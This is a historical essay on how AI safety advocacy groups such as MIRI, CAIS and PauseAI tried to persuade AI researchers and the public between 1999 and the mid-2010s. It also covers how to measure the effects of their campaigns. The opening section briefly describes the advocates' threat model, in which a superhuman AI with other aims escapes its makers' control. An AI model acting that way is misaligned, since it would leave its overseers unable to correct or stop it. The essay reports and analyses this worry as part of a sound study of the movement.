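# How AI advocacy groups have tried to win over AI researchers and the public, 1999 to 2026

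## Who the advocates are, whom they want to persuade, and how success can be measured

Since about 1999, a small but growing set of groups has tried to persuade AI researchers, educated readers and eventually the wider public that machines will one day surpass people. The earliest groups wanted to hasten superhuman AI, most of their successors want to make it safe, and some now want governments to stop it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has held all three positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute, to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date its change of aim to 2005, after its staff realized that AGI might greatly harm people or even wipe them out. MIRI's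 president, Nate Soares, now gives talks on a book he wrote with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Broadly, these groups argue that companies are trying to build AGI and may go on to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. They say nobody yet knows how to make such a system pursue what its makers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. They warn that a system that outclassed its makers and had other aims could escape their control, which could end in human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control. Writers in the field call this existential risk. The best-known short version of the argument is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed that reducing the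 risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because the statement proposes no policy, both people who build AI and people who want to ban it could sign.

The AI safety movement consists of the groups, funders and researchers who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Some work on safety inside AI companies. Others, such as the protest group PauseAI, want to halt development of the most advanced AI, and the campaign group ControlAI lists a legal ban on superintelligence among its aims in *For Strategic Partners*. Much of the money has come from one foundation, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which had granted the field $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff.

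Other movements compete for the same listeners, including AGI enthusiasts, who expect the same technology as the safety movement but look forward to it. The two groups have never been wholly separate. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who was MIRI's lead donor and became DeepMind's first investor.

Accelerationists want faster AI development with few restrictions. Opponents of regulation also have an election fund, Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* It is a network of super PACs (American committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections), and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

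AI ethics critics put present harms first, such as biased algorithms, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. Many of them regard talk of extinction as overblown and a distraction. Some also object to the movement's intellectual roots, which Gebru (a computer scientist whom Google pushed out after a dispute over a paper on language models) and Torres (a philosopher) trace to the eugenics tradition. *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes up their argument. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whom *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites, found that some researchers in the two fields confront or ignore each other, while others coexist but keep their work separate, or try to connect the fields.

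### The audiences and what they can give

AI researchers can do a movement's technical work on alignment, and reporters and legislators take a warning more seriously when it comes from them. Those employed at AI companies also have leverage over their employers, who cannot easily replace them. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, a career guide from a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, credits a 2018 letter signed by more than 3,000 Google employees with halting the company's work on AI for military targeting.

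Educated readers are people who read long blog posts, popular science books and serious magazines but do no AI research. They supply the movement with money and recruits. The movement relied at first on a small group of private donors, and much of its following formed around a shared blog, LessWrong.

Officials can make laws. California's SB-53, adopted in September 2025, requires the developers of the most advanced AI models to publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and report catastrophic incidents. The general public can vote, and can also put pressure on officials and companies through phone calls, boycotts and protests. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues for public campaigns on the grounds that policymakers in a democracy respond to what the public wants.

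For most of its history, the movement followed an elite strategy, trying to persuade a few experts and officials, rather than a mass strategy aimed at large numbers of voters. Transformer credits the elite strategy with results that include President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. The Trump administration then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Reversals like these have led some advocates to turn to the public.

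*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, an essay for fellow advocates, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people new beliefs, from framing, which changes how much weight they put on beliefs they already hold. It argues that persuasion works badly on people who know a subject well, so further attempts to persuade researchers and officials are nearly worthless, while the public has barely heard the advocates' case. One reader replied that AI researchers in particular revise their views on these questions all the time.

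Advocates who win over one audience may lose another. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that a crowd needs a simple, fixed demand, while useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now be making an unworkable demand. He also expects that once officials learn that funders organized some of the public concern, they will discount even the concern that would have existed anyway. And he fears that the most extreme protesters will damage the reputation of sober experts.

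These are predictions, and the record of other movements is mixed. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, told Transformer that radicals can either help a cause or ruin it. As an example of radicals helping, she cited Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but her group concluded from its research that the protests made home insulation a far more prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy.

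Many safety advocates and AI company leaders belong to the same social circles. Campos and Schiff think these ties have helped the safety movement build unusual coalitions, such as the one behind the CAIS sentence, but may also keep the movement's organizations from funding anything the companies would find hostile. Meanwhile, the movement largely failed to ally itself with the AI ethics critics, whom Campos and Schiff consider its more natural partners.

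### A ladder of outcomes

A campaign can reach millions of people without changing anything, so it helps to specify which result counts as success. *The Advocacy Strategy Framework*, a planning tool by Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer, distinguishes awareness of an issue, the will to act on it, and action, but campaigns about AI need a finer scale.

| Step | What it means | One measure |
|---|---|---|
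| Exposure | People meet the message | Number of people who watch a video |
| Awareness | The risk comes to mind without a prompt | Share who name AI when a pollster asks an open question about causes of extinction |
| Agreement | People accept the claim when someone puts it to them | Share who agree with the CAIS sentence |
| Salience | The issue weighs heavily against other issues | Share who name AI among the issues that decide their vote |
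| Action | People give up time, money or comfort | Attendance at protests |
| Changed policy or research | Institutions do something different | Laws in force, or the number of researchers who work on alignment |

The same public can seem convinced on one step and indifferent on another. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) estimates from a survey that 9% of British adults would name AI if asked to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Yet when YouGov put the CAIS sentence to 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed with it. The countries differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the questions. People can easily agree with a sentence they had never considered before the poll, and such agreement puts little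 pressure on politicians.

The drop from opinion to action is even larger. Nine per cent of British adults is nearly five million people. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest to date, in London in February 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists.

Campaigners who expect awareness alone to produce action are relying on what communication scholars call the information deficit model, the belief that people fail to act only because they lack knowledge. The Stanford Social Innovation Review illustrates this with the assumption that anyone who knew the risk of dying without a seat belt would wear one. Asking people what would move them to act can also mislead campaigners. When researchers asked what kind of climate message would work, people said a gentle and polite one. But LSE's *How climate movements can use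 social media* reports that urgent messages telling people what to do worked better in a trial on 350,000 people.

### Three kinds of study

A pre-post study questions the same people before and after a message, with no comparison group. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, give a clear example. Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes and then took questions and counterarguments from Kestin, a physicist there, and from the audience. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered an anonymous survey both before and after. It asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity, assuming that companies went on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not move. (The median rose from 50% to 70%,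 which sounds more dramatic, but respondents chose among seven ranges, so the median could only jump from one range to the next.)

The audience's answers changed over the evening, but the design cannot separate the effect of the argument from that of the occasion. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker make his case may feel some pressure to agree with him. The audience had also chosen to come, and its initial answers were far from typical. In a 2023 survey, the median answer from AI researchers to a similar question was 5%. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people who measured his effect, and nobody asked the audience again a month later.

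A randomized survey experiment provides the missing comparison. Researchers randomly assign respondents to groups, show each group a different message (or none) and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything else, so the effect of a message is the average answer in its group minus the average answer in the comparison group. The groups must be large. With 200 people in each and about half of them agreeing, luck can produce a gap of up to ten percentage points between two groups that saw equally effective messages. Such tests are cheap compared with a campaign. The full budget in Social Change Lab's funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk* was $52,750.

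An experiment of this kind measures a message's effect on people who read it because someone asked them to. Outside the survey, most of them would have scrolled past it. They also usually answer within minutes of reading it, and those who say they are willing to join a protest may never join one.

Repeated polls put the same question to a new representative sample every few months or years. Of the three designs, only this one can show whether opinion across a whole country has changed. The comparison holds only if the wording and the population stay the same. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the CAIS sentence in a 2024 survey, compared with 70% of American voters a year earlier, but this difference does not show that support fell, because the surveys sampled different populations. Even well-matched polls cannot show why opinion changed.

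### Who gets the credit

Suppose a group runs advertisements about AI risk nationwide in March. The share of adults who think AI could threaten humanity rises from 40% in February to 48% in April, and the group credits its campaign with the increase. But also in March, a company releases a startling new AI product that half the country tries. The two polls are equally consistent with the campaign causing the entire rise, having no effect, or even putting some people off while the product alarmed many more.

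This is the attribution problem. The group could have solved it by advertising in only half of the country's towns, chosen at random. If agreement then rose by eight points in those towns and by seven in the rest, the campaign would account for about one point of the rise. Advocates can rarely do this, because an open letter that makes the news reaches everyone at once. The large appeals of 2023 also came within months of the release of ChatGPT, which makes their effects hard to separate from those of the release.

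Political victories raise the same difficulty. In 2025 the US Senate rejected a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, with 99 senators voting against it. 80,000 Hours attributes the defeat to a coalition of child safety advocates, state officials, artists and AI safety groups. Leicht gives most of the credit to popular opposition on the right, where Steve Bannon was the loudest voice, and thinks PauseAI played a very small part by comparison. Both accounts may be partly right, but no existing poll or experiment can show how much each group contributed.

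Funders inside the movement try to assess their counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics within the movement say the grant sped up a dangerous race. Its defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant.

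Even a change that a campaign clearly caused may not have made anyone safer. Leicht contrasts this with road safety, where campaigners can count deaths and switch from seat belts to speed limits when the count stops falling. Advocates who worry about extinction have no similar measure to guide them.

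## 1999 to 2012: The first plans to spread the idea of superhuman AI

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) was the earliest detailed plan for winning people over to superhuman AI, which Yudkowsky wanted to build as fast as possible. It described how a few enthusiasts could bring about the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of intelligence greater than human. (Others also use the word for the rapid change they expect to follow.) Programmers would write a "seed AI", less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, and each improved version would be better at designing the next. Yudkowsky's target date was 2010, though he preferred 2005.

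He was in a hurry because he feared that nanotechnology, the engineering of machines on the scale of molecules, might produce weapons that could kill everyone. He hoped that a superhuman AI would arrive first and prevent this. The fear of extinction was therefore in the movement from the start, although in 1999 AI was meant to prevent extinction, not cause it.

### Whom to tell, and how much

Yudkowsky called the work of spreading ideas "memetics" and gave it two aims. He wanted as many supporters as possible, both active helpers and people who merely wished the project well. He also wanted to avoid organized opposition, which he did not yet face. These aims conflict because an article that inspires a programmer may also alarm a politician, so he planned to tell some people more than others.

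| Audience | What Yudkowsky wanted from them | What they would hear |
|---|---|---|
| Internet tycoons | Money | The whole idea |
| Programmers, especially those who write free software together | Code and research talent | The whole idea |
| Other technology enthusiasts, from science fiction fans to readers of *Wired* | Goodwill and some recruits | Ideas that would make the Singularity feel like their own |
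| Company executives | Willingness to use AI, or at least no objection | AI makes software cheaper to write |
| Politicians, television reporters and the general public | No interference | Little at first, and later a toned-down version |

He wrote that in the easiest case there would be rich believers in Silicon Valley, no meddling politicians and "no fad television programs about the Singularity". He conceded that this lack of public attention probably would not last. He thought someone else would spread the idea if his group said nothing, so he wanted favorable versions to circulate before hostile ones.

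Yudkowsky planned to begin with the founders, funders, writers and exceptional programmers he needed most, and to reach them through the technology news site Slashdot and science fiction magazines such as *Analog*. He guessed that it took at least 1,000 readers to produce one useful helper, or perhaps a tenth as many if the readers were already comfortable with futuristic technology. After that, with a reputable institute to speak for the cause, he hoped to convert Silicon Valley as a whole through *Wired* and well-known programmers. He wanted to address the general public last, and only when he had to or had the money to fight a public controversy. He thought it might be best if the Singularity never became a political issue.

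Yudkowsky also graded readers by "shock level", the most advanced technology they could comfortably think about, and advised writers not to push anyone up by more than two levels at once. A magazine article would give a mild version and a web address, the linked pages would go further, and only readers who kept following links would reach the full theory. His rule against lying was that people who later read everything should not feel the first article had deceived them. A writer could therefore stay vague about how drastically AI might remake the world, but could not describe a tamer future than he expected. Yudkowsky knew that journalists traditionally regard partial presentation as a form of lying, but he thought the web had changed this because a curious reader could now look up the rest. That is a fair defense for curious readers, but most people who see a magazine article never look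 anything up, and they would have kept the milder picture.

Yudkowsky accepted that governments might interfere, and he wanted supporters to be ready to fight AI regulation, or to evade it if they lost. If American law became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or even China. His organization, MIRI, now wants governments to stop the kind of work he was then trying to protect from them.

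He barely counted university AI researchers among his audiences. He thought that ideas from the 1950s had crippled their field, so he looked for talent among programmers and cognitive scientists instead. He wrote that telling academic AI researchers about the project might be worth the effort, but he was not sure it was worth the controversy.

### From building it to making it safe

Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, set up the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) in July 2000 to create a transhuman AI (New Statesman, 2025). Yudkowsky soon dropped the idea of an industry of volunteers and planned for a small private team instead, but he still aimed to create a transhuman AI.

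His views on safety in the original plan were far from those he later held. He described his nightmare as a board of directors that lost its nerve once the AI was ready to run. Such a board might halt the project, or demand that the programmers build in rules of conduct like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He considered such rules unworkable, and wanted the engineers to decide without interference from the board or the government, and without a vote.

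The change was gradual. By 2001 Yudkowsky had written *Creating Friendly AI*, which used "Friendly" to mean what researchers would now call aligned. Campos and Schiff date the Institute's change of aim to 2005. In 2008 Yudkowsky published a chapter on AI as both a positive and a negative factor in global risk. By 2011 the Institute's declared mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

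Critics have read the change as a tactic. Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues in a working paper on effective altruism that its promoters turned the technological optimism of the transhumanists (people who want to use technology to surpass human limits) into talk of safety, while still advocating the same technologies. The Institute did still advocate building advanced AI. Its staff told Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that they meant to see a friendly AI built before an unfriendly one and expected to assemble a team to do it. There is less support for the suggestion that the Institute used safety mainly to win influence. When Karnofsky urged the staff to prove their competence with patents or commercial products, they were reluctant, because general knowledge about building AGI could help someone else build a dangerous one.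 A group that cared only about its standing would probably have taken his advice.

### The 2011 plan: contests, a conference and a blog

Luke Muehlhauser, an intern who became executive director a few months later, wrote most of the Singularity Institute's first *Strategic Plan* (2011). It differs from the 1999 plan most clearly in its audience. The Institute now believed that the hard part was a set of unsolved problems in mathematics and philosophy, so it needed people who could solve them.

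Staff would visit universities, befriend professors who taught relevant subjects, and encourage those with many suitable students to draw attention to the Institute's ideas. They would also look for recruits at the Math Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and at TopCoder, which runs programming contests. If yearly income rose by $500,000, they would add a two-week summer program for top contestants. A reader asked Muehlhauser what he would do with $100 million. He answered in his *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he would argue the case in person to each of the world's top mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and formal philosophers, and hire those he convinced.

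Most of the Institute's contact with outsiders, however, came through two channels it already ran. One was the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that drew about 1,000 people, attracted reporters from *Time* and *The New York Times*, and had begun to make a small profit. It also played a part in the origins of DeepMind. Speakers included Ray Kurzweil, the best-known popularizer of an optimistic version of the Singularity, the Google researcher Peter Norvig and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The Institute noted that some speakers, including the philosopher David Chalmers, had gone on to do important work on its questions. But the organizers presumably invited people who were already interested, so this is weak evidence that the event changed anyone's mind. Karnofsky thought the famous names meant little because few speakers explicitly endorsed the Institute's mission.

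The other channel was LessWrong, the blog that had grown out of Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. The Institute said the blog had over 100,000 unique visitors a month and local groups in more than 25 places. Muehlhauser thought a blog about reasoning could help recruit AI researchers because nobody can run a trial of a runaway superintelligence and learn from the mistakes. He said people therefore have to reach the right answer by argument, and most of them first have to get past common errors of reasoning. The blog also brought in donors. Muehlhauser was surprised that Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction, in which the young wizard applies the scientific method to magic, raised money too. His rough estimate was that it accounted for perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money from a fundraising drive in summer 2011.

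The Institute's top priority for 2011 and 2012 was research papers aimed at outsiders. The papers would advance its work and make it more credible, which would help it raise money and find collaborators.

The Institute did all this on a small budget, which staff told Karnofsky was about $500,000 a year. In 1999 Yudkowsky had assumed that this much would pay for two programmers and that paid advocacy would have to wait until there were millions more. Instead, the Institute had a conference and a large readership long before it had a team capable of building anything.

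### Goertzel makes AGI respectable

While the Institute was appealing to donors and students, the AI entrepreneur Ben Goertzel went directly to AI researchers. He told Muehlhauser in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* that around 2002 he began editing a book by researchers who were trying to build general intelligence, and asked friends for a title. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought the phrase lacked pizazz but had no better option.

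In 2006 Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist mainly interested in human immortality, held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. They made it free and paid for it themselves so that the right people would come. Goertzel found there that many AI researchers privately hoped to build general intelligence, and some had projects under way, but they kept quiet because they feared for their reputations. A full conference followed in Memphis in 2008 and became an annual event. Goertzel then used the conference's growing legitimacy to publish an article on AGI in *AI Magazine*, the field's mainstream periodical, with co-authors from companies such as IBM.

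Goertzel said openly that one of his main goals was to attract money and collaborators to his own projects. He wrote to sympathetic researchers one by one, invited keynote speakers who did not think of themselves as AGI researchers, and kept the conference open to every technical approach. He also built a relationship with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society, which let him advertise in its magazine and send postcards to its members.

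Goertzel had an easier case to make than the Institute, because he was telling researchers they could admit to an ambition many of them already had, while the Institute wanted them to accept that success might be a disaster. He did not know whether there were also researchers who secretly wanted to work on Friendly AI, and he thought a field would be harder to start without them. He also predicted that the name would never catch on, and advised the Institute to work with groups with a reputation for being more inclusive.

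His best estimate was that his work had a serious impact, though he acknowledged that nobody can know how the field would have developed without it. The conferences took place, and the term became standard. But if many researchers were already interested in 2006, some of them might have found another way to express that interest.

### The profession answers

The AAAI gave its own view in 2009. Its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, had convened a panel of 25 researchers to consider the long-term effects of AI, including the possible loss of human control over intelligent machines. The members included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell, but not Yudkowsky or Goertzel. After months of discussion by email and phone, most of the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the California conference center where biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

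Horvitz explained the timing to The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He felt that the profession would eventually have to make some kind of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He compared the technologists' ideas to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. Talk of the Singularity had therefore moved leading AI researchers to respond, but the Institute deserves only part of the credit, if any. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the interim report by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, named Kurzweil and mentioned a forthcoming film called *The Singularity is Near*, but did not mention the Institute.

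Horvitz and Selman reported that the panel was skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion (in which computers design ever more intelligent computers), a coming singularity, and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup that studied these fears suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely such outcomes were and shifting attention to shorter-term problems. Another subgroup proposed work on privacy and on malicious uses of AI, such as computer viruses that learn about their victims. Horvitz and Selman also saw much less urgency than the biologists had faced in 1975. They wrote that AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

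Even so, the panel agreed with some of what the Institute wanted. Its members thought more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable for minimizing unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could work out how likely one was.

Not every member shared the general skepticism. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on loss of control, said in *The Singularity* (2009), on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, that computers could out-think people within a couple of decades and would certainly do so eventually. Mitchell told The New York Times that the meeting had made him want to speak out more, though mostly about how much personal data companies and governments collect.

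In 2012, a book on the Singularity reprinted the report as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, with a short reply by the machine learning researcher Itamar Arel. He thought the panel's attitude reflected disappointment that no breakthrough had come, and warned that dismissing the possibility of human-level AI might prove a mistake "of epic proportions". He mentioned deep learning, then still a niche method, as a possible source of progress.

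Opinion did shift within a few years. In a later slide talk called *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman, one of the panel's chairs, recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside the field and had struck the panel as too alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He credited the change mainly to machine perception, which had finally started to work, rather than to anyone's arguments. Selman was well placed to judge, but this is one man's recollection.

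The panel also led to a new long-running study of AI's effects, according to *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014). Advocates had helped create the pressure for a statement in 2009, and AI researchers responded by setting up their own forum with their own list of concerns.

### The dispute over rigor

The Institute planned to recruit through professors, so it needed professors to think well of it. In late 2011 a LessWrong user called quartz asked Muehlhauser what he would do about the "perceived and actual lack of rigor" in the Institute's work. Quartz wrote that essentially no academics believed the Institute was doing high-quality research. Yudkowsky had said that most of what one needs to know to build a friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AGI in general. If so, AI researchers should have recognized good work from the Institute, and they had not.

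Two of the Institute's supporters replied. James Miller, an economist at Smith College who was writing a book on the Singularity, said he believed the research was good. Carl Shulman, who worked at the Institute, reported that Chalmers considered its work on decision theory (the study of rational choice) a major advance but was frustrated that the Institute had not done more to explain it to academics. Chalmers's frustration lends some support to the complaint.

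Muehlhauser had once agreed with the critics. In March 2011, before he joined the Institute, he had urged it to publish in mainstream journals so that donors and researchers would take it seriously. He changed his mind a month later, after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area and talking to the staff. He now argued that more people read a good blog post than a journal article, and that journal articles took dozens of hours to polish, took between four months and two years to be published, and were a poor place for ideas that sounded strange. He cited the Polymath Project as an example of a faster method. In that project, the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help with an unsolved problem. After 37 days and about 800 comments, Gowers was confident that they had solved it.

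The comparison did not help him much, because Gowers had already won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, and his volunteers produced a proof that other mathematicians could check. A reader made a similar objection to the Institute, asking where the progress was if it existed to solve the most important problems in mathematics and computer science. Muehlhauser replied, "I couldn't agree more." He estimated that the thinking was already done for 30 to 40 papers, but said he lacked the researchers to write them. He also thought the shortage of published research might be many people's real reason for rejecting the Institute.

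Some readers suspected a deeper problem, because the Institute considered part of its work too dangerous to publish and outsiders could not tell secrecy from a lack of rigor. Muehlhauser answered that plenty of research could be published safely, and that he was preparing a public list of unsolved problems. His case against journals made sense for people who were already convinced and wanted quick results. But academics who had never heard of the Institute were likely to judge it by its publications, as he had pointed out in March.

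### What the advocates had won by 2012

Yudkowsky's target dates had passed without a seed AI, but by then the Institute had turned against rushing to build one. Its advocacy should therefore be judged by how well it met its other aims, which were to raise money, recruit people, gain standing among AI researchers and avoid organized opposition.

The Institute did best at raising money, though from few people. In the year before February 2011 it took in between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became a donor after spending several days around the Bay Area looking for someone who could refute the Institute's ideas and, according to its staff, finding nobody. This was close to Yudkowsky's hope in 1999 for at least one donor rich enough to end worries about funds. Readers of LessWrong gave too. Some of GiveWell's followers were also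 interested, and Karnofsky mentioned in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that GiveWell had received several requests for its view on the value of a donation. His knowledge of the subject then came from LessWrong, a related blog and a conversation with the Institute's president. He later helped to lead Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, so LessWrong may have mattered more for reaching him than for reaching its ordinary visitors.

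Recruits were scarcer. By Yudkowsky's rule of one helper per 1,000 readers, an audience of 100,000 should have produced about a hundred helpers. In early 2011 the Institute had four salaried employees and three people who worked for room, board and $1,500 a month, besides its visiting fellows. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LessWrong, because Yudkowsky was counting people who read to the end, which many of the monthly visitors surely did not, and because it leaves out volunteers and donors. But the blog was meant to produce researchers, and one commenter in 2011 could not name any full-time Friendly AI researcher it had brought in. Shulman replied that talented mathematicians and programmers were showing more interest, and that some had started doctorates in AI, but he did not dispute the point. Muehlhauser was the best example of a LessWrong recruit, and the research team shrank when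 he became director.

The evidence of AI researchers' views comes from one skeptical panel, a few friendly individuals and the impressions of critics, not from a survey of the field. Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) discussed an endorsement from Moshe Looks, whom Tallinn described as Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers really should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". But Looks was already working on AGI, and the AAAI panel is a better guide to what prominent researchers thought. On that evidence, the Institute had not persuaded the profession, and Goertzel had probably done more to change what AI researchers felt able to discuss.

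No organized opposition to the Institute had appeared. The nearest thing to a counter-campaign was the AAAI subgroup's suggestion that scientists reassure the public. Yudkowsky's caution may have helped a little to avoid opposition, but by 2011 the Institute was seeking publicity by running a public conference and courting reporters. A likelier explanation is that almost nobody outside a small circle thought the Institute's ideas would affect them.

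The sharpest criticism came from Karnofsky (2012), who accepted much of the argument. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he evaluated the Institute as a charity and declined to recommend it. He argued that its claims about its work were wrong and badly defended, that the work might even raise the risk of a catastrophe, and that the organization did not seem suited to the task. Muehlhauser replied in a comment on the essay that some of the objections were correct, especially those about the Institute's past competence, and that the Institute had never clearly explained in writing why the others were mistaken. He promised to fix both problems, and in 2013 the Institute pulled back from public outreach to concentrate on research.

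## 2013 to 2016: Turning from public outreach to universities and leading researchers

In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its yearly conference to Singularity University, a Californian organization that runs courses on new technology. It also handed its classes in clear thinking to a new group, the Center for Applied Rationality, and took its present name, MIRI. From then on it planned to focus almost entirely on research.

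MIRI (2013) gave two reasons for putting less effort into public outreach. Its staff doubted that more outreach would add much to what they had already achieved. Two more prestigious groups had also started to make the same case: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

MIRI also shifted its research toward mathematics. Much of its earlier work was about strategy, such as how AI might develop and what people could already do about it. University researchers rarely took up such work, which crossed several disciplines, was speculative and rested on assumptions that many of them did not share. MIRI thought mathematics could get academic "traction" more easily, because a mathematician can enjoy a clearly stated problem without believing that anything important depends on it. When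 MIRI posted a draft of a new result in logic on its blog, Tim Gowers commented within hours.

Singularity University's offer to buy the conference also played a part in the cut. Muehlhauser, still MIRI's director, wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the staff had provisionally decided on the cut in mid-2012, when the offer came. They would have kept running the conference if the sale had fallen through, so they must have seen some value in it.

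By the end of 2013, Muehlhauser had a little evidence about which kinds of outreach worked. MIRI had given talks on controlling superintelligence at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and two smaller technology companies, to audiences he remembered as 15 to 40 people. He had no specific evidence that these talks had done any good beyond keeping MIRI in touch with existing supporters. Talks at a gathering of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, had brought in donations. He also asked new donors and researchers how they first came across MIRI's ideas, and the most common answer was Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction.

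Muehlhauser concluded that most strangers had to absorb too many unfamiliar ideas before a warning about superintelligence made sense to them, and that it was easier to start with people who already wanted to reason better. MIRI had given away more than 2,500 paperback copies of the story's opening chapters, and he planned to distribute more. But he questioned only readers who later turned up, so he could not tell how many others had enjoyed the story and done nothing.

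### Problems for mathematicians

MIRI held five research workshops in 2013. One of their main subjects was the Löbian obstacle, a puzzle about an AI that will replace itself with a new version only if it can prove that the new version's reasoning is sound. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. The AI therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could approve a successor with a weaker system of proof, but that successor could only approve one with a still weaker system.

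The workshops reached 35 researchers. According to MIRI, 15 had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science, and only three held faculty posts. MIRI expected to hire two of the participants, and it published about as much research on Friendly AI that year as in all its previous years combined. But the participants did less independent work afterwards than Muehlhauser had hoped. When he spoke to leading researchers, they most often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or was too unclear to be worth reading.

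Choosing problems for their appeal to mathematicians also caused confusion about what MIRI believed. Yudkowsky considered the Löbian obstacle a good way to start thinking about self-modifying machines, but he did not claim that anyone would have to overcome it to build a safe AI. He valued it largely because he could state it precisely enough for other people to work on. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, had heard him say this several times and still assumed that MIRI thought it was a real hurdle to building safe AI.

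### Unsafe software or superintelligence?

Steinhardt was one of a small group of sympathetic critics who thought MIRI was trying to win over the wrong academics. On October 27, 2013, he, Karnofsky of GiveWell and Dario Amodei met with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, begins with Karnofsky explaining that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often complained to each other about MIRI's bad strategy.

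Karnofsky argued that the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself, and that it needed a large and varied community of brilliant academics. He thought MIRI should try to turn the problem into a field like string theory. He wanted MIRI to spend more time with people who worked on AI, such as Steinhardt, and less with whichever academics happened to take an interest.

Yudkowsky doubted that this would work. He thought MIRI might persuade AI researchers that a highly intelligent machine could have any goal, even making paperclips, but not that a machine with nearly all human values might still produce a worthless future. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, had tried and failed to engage academics, and he said this had shaped much of his strategy. Amodei thought Foresight had been wrong about some of the science. If so, its failure is a poor guide to how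 academics would treat a sound argument.

MIRI (2014) listed the disagreements that remained. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Amodei and Steinhardt believed academics needed only a description in plain English, because their training had taught them to turn such descriptions into formal problems. Yudkowsky expected MIRI would have to solve 50% to 80% of each problem before it could hand the rest to anyone else.

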